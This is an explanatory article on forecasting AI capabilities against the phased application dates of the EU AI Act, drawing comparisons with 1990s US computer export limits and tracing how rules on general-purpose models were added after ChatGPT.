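# Forecasting which AI systems will exist when legal deadlines take effect

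## Phased legal deadlines and how AI capability is forecast

Laws on artificial intelligence usually apply in phases. Their obligations take effect on set dates, called application dates or deadlines, that fall months or years after the law is adopted. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest of these laws, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the last of its main obligations take effect on 2 August 2028. Developers release new AI models throughout that period, so anyone working out what the law will regulate in practice needs to forecast which systems will exist on each date and what they will be able to do.

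Phasing gives companies time to change their products and authorities time to put in place the staff and procedures they need for enforcement. *Recital 179*, in the Act's preamble, explains the EU legislators' choices. They set 2 August 2026 as the general date. They brought the outright bans forward to February 2025 because they judged the risks unacceptable and wanted the bans to have an effect elsewhere, such as in civil lawsuits, even before any authority could enforce them. They set August 2025 for the rules on supervisory and certifying bodies so that these would be working before the general date. They chose the same date for providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models), citing the rapid pace of technological advancement and adoption.

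Delaying a rule's start date gives providers time to comply, but it also creates a forecasting problem. Legislators set the date and define what the rule covers when they adopt it, and regulators must then apply it to whatever systems exist on that date. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that GPT-4 and similar models already exceeded this threshold. Legislators could only estimate how many others would exceed it by August 2025.

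Legal scholars call a wider version of this difficulty the "pacing problem". *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), citing 2011 work by Gary Marchant, describes it as law's tendency to react late and therefore to little effect. The same paper points out that law can also adapt between one statute and the next, because legislatures amend it and courts interpret it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) instead warns that premature regulation may lock in early designs and stifle experimentation, and argues that a well-designed legal system rarely needs to respond to a new technology at all. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), which questioned specialists in European AI policy in successive rounds, found no strong consensus on whether the AI Act's risk-based approach would prove future-proof. One participant observed that the Act took several years to draft and still struck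 many people as rushed.

The arguments for legislating early and for waiting both depend on whether broad legal categories will still fit the AI systems that exist three years later. If they do, legislating early does little harm and waiting brings little benefit. If they do not, the early law will not regulate those systems as intended, although waiting leaves people without protection in the meantime.

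### The EU timetable

The Act's dates have changed once, in July 2026, when the EU amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the general application date. The table shows the dates as of December 2026. The current dates come from the Omnibus and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Most of the original dates are in the Act as first adopted, in *Article 111*, and in *Article 113*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

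| Obligation | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| General provisions, including staff training in AI ("AI literacy"); the first eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of providers of new general-purpose models; supervisory bodies in place; rules on penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, including by fines | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
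| Transparency duties, such as disclosing that a user is dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | None (new in 2026) | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing scheme) in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
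| Duties for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set out three separate dates for these models. New models have had to comply since August 2025, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026, and older models have until August 2027. The year between duty and enforcement was deliberate, and the Commission explains that providers of the most advanced models already had to notify it of those models and assess and mitigate systemic risks during that time. The Commission's current timeline leaves out the August 2027 date, but the Omnibus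 did not change the provision that sets it.

High-risk systems follow a different rule, which changes what a forecaster has to predict. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. EU legislators clarified in the Omnibus that one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a CV-sorting program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical copies after 2 December without meeting the new requirements, which gives it a reason to launch early. The exemption may not last long if the developer replaces the product's underlying model every few months and authorities treat each replacement as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That date was already in the 2024 Act, although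 the law firm Cooley lists it among the 2026 extensions.

A forecast for the December 2027 deadline therefore concerns the systems that companies will launch or redesign from that day on. Most systems in use that day will be older.

### Three ways of forecasting capability

One method projects training compute, the total arithmetic used to adjust a model's billions of numerical settings during training. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as one addition or one multiplication. Analysts estimate the training compute of past models from what developers disclose, or from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. They then fit a growth rate to these estimates and extend the trend to the application date. By assuming how far other developers trail the largest training run, they can also estimate how many models will pass a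 given threshold. The method suits the AI Act because the law includes a compute figure that forecasters can compare directly with their projections. However, training compute does not directly measure what a model can do.

Projections of this kind assume exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. With a doubling time of *d* months, a quantity grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The AI Act originally left 24 months between its entry into force and the rules for high-risk systems in the listed areas, and the present date leaves 40 months. If some measure of AI doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold in 24 months and about 100-fold in 40. If the true doubling time is nine months, it grows only about 22-fold in 40 months. A forecaster who wrongly assumed six months would therefore overestimate growth by a factor of two and a half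 over 24 months and nearly five over 40 months. Postponing a deadline gives companies and authorities more time, but it also makes it harder to predict which systems will exist when the deadline arrives.

A second approach is to ask specialists, or superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments), for a probability or a range. For example, researchers might ask how likely it is that some model will score above 80% on a named test by the end of next year. The question must be precise enough that its answer will not be disputed later. A forecaster who gives a range usually states a median, which the result is equally likely to fall above or below, and a 90% interval, which should contain the true value nine times in ten. Researchers also use "median" for the middle answer in a group, which can hide wide disagreement among its members. A forecaster whose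 90% intervals contain the true value only half the time is overconfident, and researchers can detect this once the answers to enough questions are known. Forecasters can also take into account things with no trend line, such as an election or a standards committee that is running late. Their answers are still judgements, however, and they may share the same blind spots.

The remaining method extends trends in test results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models released years apart. Forecasters can plot the best score against release date and extend the curve, but a percentage score cannot exceed 100, and a benchmark stops being informative once the leading models approach that limit. A measure called the time horizon avoids this problem. Researchers record how long human experts need for each of many tasks, run a model on the same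 tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however quickly the model works. Because task length has no upper limit, forecasters can describe the trend with a doubling time and extend it to an application date. However, the tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks, and the longest tasks are few and costly to time.

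The AI Act does not use time horizons or test scores as legal thresholds, so someone still has to judge what forecasts based on benchmark trends or expert answers imply for a legal rule. For example, they would have to judge what a forecast of ten-hour tasks implies for a rule on hiring software. Compute projections largely avoid this difficulty.

### How a date can be overtaken

A legal deadline is overtaken if, before it arrives, the systems it covers develop beyond what the rule was designed for, the legislature moves the date, or someone withdraws the rule. AI capability, the readiness of standards and authorities, and politics can each cause this.

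AI progress can make a rule outdated because many more models cross a threshold than legislators expected, or because new systems work in ways that the legal categories describe badly. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* examines the second problem. Much of the progress in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, has come from ever larger pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. The paper argues that if this approach stopped producing gains, many more companies would probably produce frontier models and progress would come from new sources, leaving the EU's AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, to spread scarce staff over a wider field. The paper does not conclude that legislators should have been vague, since rules need some specificity to mean anything. The Omnibus guards against the same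 danger in a modest way. Its list of technologies for certifying bodies ends with an entry for "other emerging AI technologies", including agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), and the Commission may amend the list without a new law.

The newest prohibition, which covers AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material, took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), 22 months after the first eight. The European Union's legislators justified it by technological and societal developments since 2024 and mentioned the "widespread use" of such systems. To anticipate that justification, a forecast would have needed to cover both what image models could do and how many people would use them to generate such material.

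A rule can fit existing AI and still be unworkable on its date because companies or regulators aren't ready. Companies may lack harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that companies that follow these standards are legally presumed to comply. A member state may also not yet have named the authority that will check companies' compliance. EU legislators gave these two delays as their reasons for postponing the high-risk rules in 2026. Predicting such delays doesn't require a forecast of AI, and the progress of the standards committees would have been a better guide to that postponement than AI benchmarks.

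A rule changes for political reasons when a new government, a lobbying campaign or a wish to cut costs for business leads legislators to delay, weaken or repeal it. The causes overlap, because even when a standard is missing, legislators have to vote to move the date. Telling them apart requires looking at the reasons legislators gave and whether the rule could have worked on its original date. A date is not overtaken if the change comes after it. For example, the duty on companies to ensure AI literacy among their staff applied from February 2025 as planned, and nearly 18 months later the Omnibus softened it to a duty to take supporting measures.

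Forecasts of AI mostly concern frontier models, but most regulators inspect other systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses that include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates applicants for credit, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Some of these products use techniques much older than large language models, so the Omnibus's list for certifying bodies starts with expert systems, which apply hand-written rules. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and its AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most other systems. Frontier forecasts therefore bear directly on the Commission's work. They matter to national inspectors only after a delay, which may be years for a bank's credit-scoring formula but only weeks for a recruitment tool whose maker rents access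 to the latest model.

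## The United States' computer export limits of the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States required companies to get a licence from the Commerce Department to export computers faster than a numerical limit. Officials wanted to keep powerful computers away from governments that might use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Ordinary machines kept reaching the limit, so each time officials set it, they had to judge which machines would be on general sale before the next revision.

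The limits were set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, explains that this rating reflects how quickly a computer's processors carry out instructions and how many bits they handle at a time. It ignores software, so two computers with the same rating can differ widely in how fast they finish a particular job.

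In January 1985, before the MTOPS unit existed, the Commerce Department stopped requiring export licences for personal computers such as the IBM PC-XT because factories around the world were making too many to track. The first MTOPS limit, 195, came from a 1991 agreement with Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers. That same year, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground*, which did not represent the main panel's views, called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and favoured some form of indexing. By early 1993 the limit also applied to workstations, the desktop computers that engineers and designers use. When Bill Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics that February, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's products now exceeded it.

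### Seven revisions

The government raised the limit seven times between 1994 and 2002. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, had the strictest limits short of a near-total ban. The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries. The figures for the early years come from Goodman and colleagues, and the rest come from a Congressional Research Service report, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

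| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Months since previous limit | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | – | – |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 32 | 7.7-fold |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 23 | 4.7-fold |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 42 | 1.8-fold |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 7 | 1.6-fold |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 6 | 1.4-fold |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 5 | 3.0-fold |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 12 | 2.2-fold |

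The limit was lower for military buyers in Tier 3, at 2,000 MTOPS in the 1996 rules and 6,500 in the 1999 revision. The government dropped the distinction in 2000.

Over the whole period the limit rose 974-fold, which is just under ten doublings in 127 months, or one about every 13 months. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the same rise as taking eight years. That would mean the limit doubled about every ten months, but the 195 figure was already two years old when GAO's eight years began.

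The average covers a long pause followed by rapid increases. At the pace of January 1996 to July 1999, the limit would have taken more than four years to double. Over the next 30 months, it doubled every seven and a half months. Extending the earlier trend from July 1999 would have given a limit of about 18,000 MTOPS in January 2002, a tenth of the actual one. The government had left the limit unchanged for three and a half years while chip makers kept improving their products. Goodman and colleagues had written in 1995 that officials tended to put off reviews until industry pressure built up.

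McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers in 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Many of these consumer machines would therefore have needed an export licence under the 1996 limit.

### The waiting period in the 1998 defence act

Congress slowed some of these increases after American computers had reached Russia and China without licences. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) counts 17 that went to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1997 Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. Officials also had to check on each of these computers after delivery.

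The President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS notice level, but the new level took effect only six months after a written justification reached Congress. The justification had to cover the availability of such computers abroad, their possible military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. At the average rate at which the licence limit grew, the notice level needed would have risen by nearly 40% during those six months.

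Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for ordinary buyers, during one of these waits, at the end of August 1999. Clinton had notified Congress on 26 July that the notice level would rise from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS, but the higher level could not apply until early 2000. For several months, the old level therefore still covered sales of the G4 to Tier 3 countries. Apple advertised the G4 as a supercomputer whose export the government restricted.

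In August 2000 the President raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, GAO reported. The accompanying change to the notice level took another 180 days and began to apply on 28 February 2001, according to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002). By then the January 2001 revision had already tripled the licence limit, so the new notice level was out of date when it took effect.

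Congress shortened the act's notification period to 60 days in October 2000, and the January 2002 increase took effect about two months after its announcement. Inspections also fell behind. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a senior Commerce official testified in January 2002 that about 700 checks were outstanding, some of them on computers that were no longer advanced enough to control. The law still required inspectors to visit these computers, although selling them no longer required a licence.

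### Forecasting which computers were beyond control

The 1996 limits rested largely on the Stanford study, an early example of a technology forecast made for a regulator. Goodman and colleagues had about three months in 1995 to recommend a new limit. They reasoned that a workable limit had to be higher than the speed of any computer that foreign buyers could get regardless of the rules, but low enough to cover the computers that important military work required.

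The lower level depended on what makes a computer hard to keep track of. Small machines are easier to move than large ones, and old machines are resold second-hand. When machines are sold through dealers, the manufacturer is unsure who owns them, and the problem grows with the number sold. A low entry price attracts more buyers. Some computers also let the owner add processors without the manufacturer's help. In 1994, a buyer could get a two-processor Silicon Graphics machine for $128,000 and later expand it towards the 18-processor version, which cost $1.2 million. An exporter could therefore sell a computer that was below the limit, and its owner could later upgrade it past the limit.

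The researchers used these properties, without a formula to combine them, to judge which commercial machines the government could no longer control, and then took the fastest of those. They assumed that a model could no longer be controlled about two years after it first shipped, once its maker had sold many units and a second-hand market had formed. The resulting lower levels were roughly 4,200 MTOPS for 1995, 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997. They expected the figure to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

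The two-year lag made the short-range forecasts much safer than they look. The machines that would be uncontrollable in 1997 were already coming onto the market in 1995, so the researchers could read their speeds from manufacturers' specifications. They still had to predict how quickly those machines would spread. The weak point was the lag itself. The researchers acknowledged that it might be only one year for some models, which would bring each level forward by a year. Their figure for the end of the decade was riskier because it depended on computers that did not yet exist.

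For the upper level, the researchers reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications of computing and interviewed some of the engineers. They asked what the least powerful computer was that could do the job, which most of the engineers had never considered. One group of applications started at around 7,000 MTOPS and another at around 10,000. Very little military work needed a computer between 4,000 and 7,000, so a limit of 7,000 would give up control over almost no military applications beyond those where control was already lost.

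The government set the limit for civilian buyers at 7,000. Goodman and colleagues had forecast that ordinary machines would pass that figure in 1997. They had recommended a review at least every twelve months for this reason, and they warned that few detailed projections would stay accurate for much more than a year. The government next raised the limit three and a half years later.

The study's figures imply a doubling about every 28 months. Extending that trend to January 2002 gives about 29,000 MTOPS, less than a sixth of the limit that the President announced that month. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the study, which gave 16,000 MTOPS only as a level that machines would exceed and left most networks of linked computers out of its calculation. Still, it suggests that a sound two-year forecast quickly loses its value when officials extend it to six years.

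In 1998 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration released a follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, which found controls on hardware still viable but much weaker than before. The Bureau declared the 1995 predictions correct because computers above 2,000 MTOPS were widely available by 1997. This tested the forecast very little, since the 1995 study had predicted a level of 7,600 MTOPS for 1997 and had put the level well above 2,000 already when it was published.

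### GAO's criticisms and the government's replies

In a 1998 report, GAO found no empirical evidence in the Stanford study that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were beyond control. The researchers had called the cost of tracking them intolerable without estimating it, and their threshold for "too many units to track" ranged from about 200 to several thousand. The study also omitted an assigned assessment of how countries of concern might use such computers. Its principal author replied that the government did not collect the necessary data. The Commerce Department defended the 7,000 MTOPS limit by citing Defense Department information on military applications above that speed. Nobody could explain the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers, which was less than half the speed the researchers considered controllable.

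GAO inquired abroad and found that foreign manufacturers were not readily supplying Tier 3 countries with unrestricted computers above 2,000 MTOPS, which also seemed to count against the forecast. But Goodman and colleagues had expected American machines to leak through dealers, and at least one case fits that description. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute in 1997. The machine was back in the United States that November, so the controls still had some effect. The study was probably right about how computers would get past the controls and overconfident about how soon control would end.

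In 2002 the government made the opposite error and raised the limit for machines that hardly existed. The President justified the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and he listed ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making such a server by May 2002. Others planned theirs for 2003 or later, or had no plans, because they saw little software or demand for such servers. Officials had not formally studied foreign supply. They had taken the forecast from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase. Unlike the Stanford researchers, who had counted machines two years after they went on sale, the officials relied on machines that companies had yet to ship.

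The Commerce Department insisted that its review had been thorough. It conceded that the market might not have developed as quickly as expected, but argued that buyers could reach the same speeds by linking many small computers into clusters that work as one. The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but maintained that the conclusion was still right, because clusters could handle the vast majority of the relevant work. GAO responded by citing an October 2001 Defense Department analysis that found clusters did not match stand-alone machines. Defense Department officials disagreed among themselves on this point.

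GAO had the stronger argument about the forecast because it checked with the manufacturers, but its case for keeping the limit lower was weaker. In December 2000 it had called the controls ineffective because they could not stop buyers from linking uncontrolled machines, and the Commerce Department quoted that statement back to GAO. Computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's own needs. GAO thought this made a study of the military risks essential, while the State Department thought it raised the question of what any remaining controls could protect.

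### Replacing MTOPS, and the comparison with training compute

Clustering weakened the limits and also made MTOPS a less useful measure. An MTOPS rating described a single machine and did not account for how quickly it fetched data from memory or exchanged data with other machines, and those speeds often determine how useful a cluster is. In 2000 and 2001, GAO and two expert panels called for an end to MTOPS. But Congress had written the unit into the 1998 act, so the Commerce Department argued that only a change in the law could replace it. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions.

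The change came through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of countries that coordinate their export controls. In December 2005 its members approved a measure called adjusted peak performance, which the United States adopted in 2006. They did so although the State Department had told GAO in 2002 that a similar measure had the same faults as MTOPS and that Wassenaar members would not accept it. Adjusted peak performance is given in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, the high-precision arithmetic common in scientific simulation, so general-purpose chips no longer get a higher rating for their other operations. Critics pointed out that it still measured speed, and that advancing technology would keep overtaking limits based on speed.

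Limits on AI training compute, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, have the same weakness. They use an amount of computation as a measure of danger, and it becomes a less reliable measure as chips get cheaper and methods improve. Goodman and colleagues found that new algorithms in weapons design kept reducing the computing power a given problem required. A fixed limit can therefore cover harmless products while missing dangerous work that has become more efficient.

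MTOPS measures a computer's speed, while training compute is the total number of operations performed over weeks or months of training. A computer at the 2002 export limit would need about 1.7 million years to perform 10^25 operations. Because the total includes every chip in a training run, a developer cannot stay below a training-compute limit by linking small machines, which was the easiest way around the MTOPS limit. Consumer products also do not cross a training-compute limit as the G4 crossed the MTOPS limit, because reaching it takes a large and deliberate investment. Regulators also have far fewer developers to watch than computer buyers. Control is harder after training, because anyone who obtains a copy of the finished model can run it with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it.

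## The drafting of the EU AI Act and the arrival of ChatGPT

American export officials fell behind because they left a number unchanged while computers improved. The EU had a different problem with its AI Act, whose categories stopped fitting the leading AI systems during negotiations. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The final Act, published in July 2024, included a chapter that was not in the Commission's proposal.

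### What the Commission assumed in 2021

The European Commission modelled its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) on EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer decides what a product is for, checks it against the rules for that kind of product, and sells it. An AI system's risk class depended on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider had in mind, including the specific context and conditions. Providers of high-risk systems also had to test them against measures suited to that purpose and train them on data that represented the people on whom they were intended to be used.

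The law defined its scope with lists. One annex named the techniques that counted as AI, and another named high-risk uses in eight areas, such as hiring and policing. The Commission could add to both lists without a new law, but only uses within those eight areas and techniques similar to those already listed. Officials described the result several times as "future-proof".

The European Commission appears to have had relatively inexpensive systems in mind when it drafted the Act. It put the price of an average high-risk system at around €170,000 and the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000. It expected enforcement at EU level to need ten full-time posts, five of them to support a board of national authorities and none to supervise the developers of large models.

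The Commission partly addressed generative AI in its proposal. Its definition of AI covered software that produces "content", and it proposed that people should know when they were dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. The preamble also listed "pre-trained models" among the components whose suppliers should cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies using them. But the proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added one later, according to the European Parliament's research service.

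If a company had built a recruitment tool on a language model rented from OpenAI, the company would have been the provider under the proposal and would have had to vouch for the quality of training data it had never seen. OpenAI had chosen the data but had not designed the model for recruitment, so the high-risk duties would probably not have applied to OpenAI.

### What forecasters could have known in April 2021

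The Commission did much of its preparation before the most relevant evidence appeared. It set up an expert group in 2018 and held its public consultation from 19 February to 14 June 2020. OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, so few of the 1,215 contributors could have taken it into account. The Commission still had almost eleven months after GPT-3's publication to revise its draft.

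By then, researchers had good evidence that language models would keep improving. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained models of many sizes and measured how well each predicted the next piece of a text. The prediction error, called the loss, fell along a smooth curve as training compute grew. When compute *C* was used as efficiently as possible, the loss was proportional to *C*^(−0.05), so each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about 11%. Some of the trends held over more than a ten-million-fold range, which gave forecasters a reason to expect further gains from larger training runs.

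GPT-3 showed what those gains could mean in practice. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and colleagues (2020) described a model with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its 2019 predecessor. They had it translate, answer questions and do arithmetic by putting a few examples in the prompt, without retraining it for each task. They also listed likely misuses, including phishing, misinformation and fraudulent student essays. In March 2021, a month before the Commission published its proposal, OpenAI reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, which was by then a commercial product.

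However, the scaling curve predicted average error, not which skills a larger model would gain. In the GPT-3 experiments, a version with 13 billion parameters solved only about half of two-digit additions, while the full model solved nearly all of them. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the curve, and a forecaster in 2021 would have had similar trouble predicting when, or whether, a model would write usable legal advice or working software.

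Public adoption was even harder to predict. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, although OpenAI had been selling developers access to closely related models for months. The company had tuned the new model for conversation and put it on a free website. Forecasters could not have learned from compute projections that these changes would be enough to bring language models to the general public.

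It is therefore fair to criticise the Commission for assuming that each system has one purpose, when GPT-3 already had many, but not for failing to predict ChatGPT.

### How general-purpose AI entered the law

The Council noticed the gap within months. Its Slovenian presidency circulated a new draft on 29 November 2021, a year and a day before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) mentioned generative systems that produce text, video or images, and added an article on general-purpose AI. The article left such systems outside the law until someone gave them a regulated purpose or built them into a product that had one. Whoever did so would become the provider and take on a provider's duties.

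This approach is defensible because the same model can summarise novels or reject job applicants, and a company selling a recruitment tool built on it knows far more about the applicants than the model's developer does. But that company often cannot inspect the model or correct faults that arose in training. If the law places every duty on the company, it may require something that only the developer can do.

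France took over the presidency in January 2022 and changed course. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that national officials discussed the new French text on 17 May. The text gave image and speech recognition as examples of general-purpose functions, which suggests the drafters had ready-made components in mind at least as much as chatbots.

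The Czech presidency completed the Council's position that autumn. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) gave general-purpose systems their own title with three articles. If such a system might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one, its provider would have to meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements. The Commission had built its proposal on the assumption that a system has an intended purpose, but for these providers the Council's text replaced "intended purpose" with "possible use".

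They left the adaptation to the Commission, which would have had up to 18 months after the law's entry into force to write the detailed rules. This spared legislators from guessing what future models would need, but developers would have had to wait for the rules. Counted from the Act's actual entry into force, the deadline would have been February 2026, six months after the final Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

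A provider could avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, but only if it did so in good faith and did not have enough reason to expect misuse. The maker of a chatbot with millions of users would have found these conditions hard to meet.

National ambassadors unanimously backed this text on 18 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. In a statement on the Council's plans published the same day, the employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It also complained that companies could not plan investments if the Council left the method for identifying high-risk uses to later rules. Ministers adopted the position on 6 December, according to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022).

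Legislators were already considering general-purpose AI when ChatGPT arrived, but ChatGPT changed what they wanted to do about it. Parliament's committees had planned to vote in the first quarter of 2023 but voted in May, after OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 in March. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June.

Parliament proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", a term that Stanford researchers had introduced in August 2021 for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Developers would have to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and register them in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Unlike the Council, Parliament applied its duties even to models with no possible high-risk use.

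In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules of this kind and proposed codes of conduct instead. They argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI, not in the models. Slovenia's presidency had reasoned similarly two years earlier, but by now Europe also had developers to protect, such as the French company Mistral, which was founded that spring and was building general-purpose models.

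Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. They required all providers of general-purpose models to supply technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk, identified mainly by training compute, would also have to test for dangerous capabilities, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. GPT-4 was the obvious candidate for this second group. The negotiators kept the high-risk lists and added the rules for general-purpose models as a second system of regulation.

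If the institutions had reached agreement in 2022, the Act would probably have covered language models only through their high-risk uses, and the EU would have needed to amend it almost at once. The long negotiation delayed legal protection by more than a year, but it allowed legislators to write the chapter on general-purpose AI models after GPT-4 was released.

### How legislators chose the application dates

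The Commission based its proposed dates on how long administrators needed to prepare. Before the main rules applied, supervisory bodies had to exist and officials had to finish a database of high-risk systems. The Commission did not forecast what AI would be able to do by then. Its proposal also gave two different periods before the main rules would apply, 24 months after entry into force in the legal text and a year and a half after adoption in the financial statement.

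Legislators kept 24 months as the general period but changed much of the rest of the timetable. The table compares the time between entry into force and application in the proposal and in the Act as first adopted.

| Part of the law | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 24 months | 6 months |
| Supervisory and certifying bodies | 3 months | 12 months |
| Penalties | 12 months | 12 months |
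| General-purpose models | No chapter | 12 months |
| High-risk systems in listed areas | 24 months | 24 months |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 24 months | 36 months |

Under the Commission's plan, national penalties would have been ready a year before the bans took effect. Legislators reversed that order in the final Act, applying the bans after six months and the penalties after twelve. Recital 179 gives reasons for the reversal but not for the choice of those two periods.

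Legislators counted the Act's deadlines from its entry into force, so the dates also depended on when they finished the law. Parliament gave its main approval in March 2024, before the European elections in June, and the Council followed in May. The EU published the Act on 12 July, and it entered into force 20 days later. If publication had taken three months longer, every deadline would have fallen about three months later, regardless of how fast AI was developing.

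The drafters had to look further ahead than these periods suggest. The bans applied 45 months after the Commission proposed the law. The rules for high-risk systems in the listed areas were due after 63 months, and the Omnibus has extended that to 79. The chapter on general-purpose models is the newest and had the shortest wait, with fewer than 20 months between the December 2023 agreement and the application date.

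### The bans of February 2025

The first deadline, 2 February 2025, arrived on schedule. The Commission had proposed four bans in 2021, on subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions. The Council extended the social scoring ban to private companies. The final Act had four more bans:

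- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce traits such as race, religion or political opinions

Legislators, above all in Parliament, made these four additions to the list because they wanted stricter rules for technology that already existed, not in response to language models. The American company Clearview AI, for example, had become notorious in January 2020 for collecting billions of facial images.

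The Commission published its guidelines on the AI Act's bans slightly late. On 3 February, Agence Europe's *First rules of AI Act come into force* (2025) still described them as forthcoming, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) shows that they came out the next day. Even then, the Commission had approved only a draft. It put off formal adoption to allow time to translate the text into all EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). Pingen's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the guidelines are non-binding. Companies therefore had to comply with the bans before they knew how the Commission interpreted them, and this delay was unrelated to AI progress.

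The models available that week were far more capable than those of April 2021. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 worked through problems in long chains of reasoning before answering, and anyone could download R1. On 2 February itself, OpenAI announced deep research, an agent that searches the web for several minutes and writes a report with references, something GPT-3 could not do.

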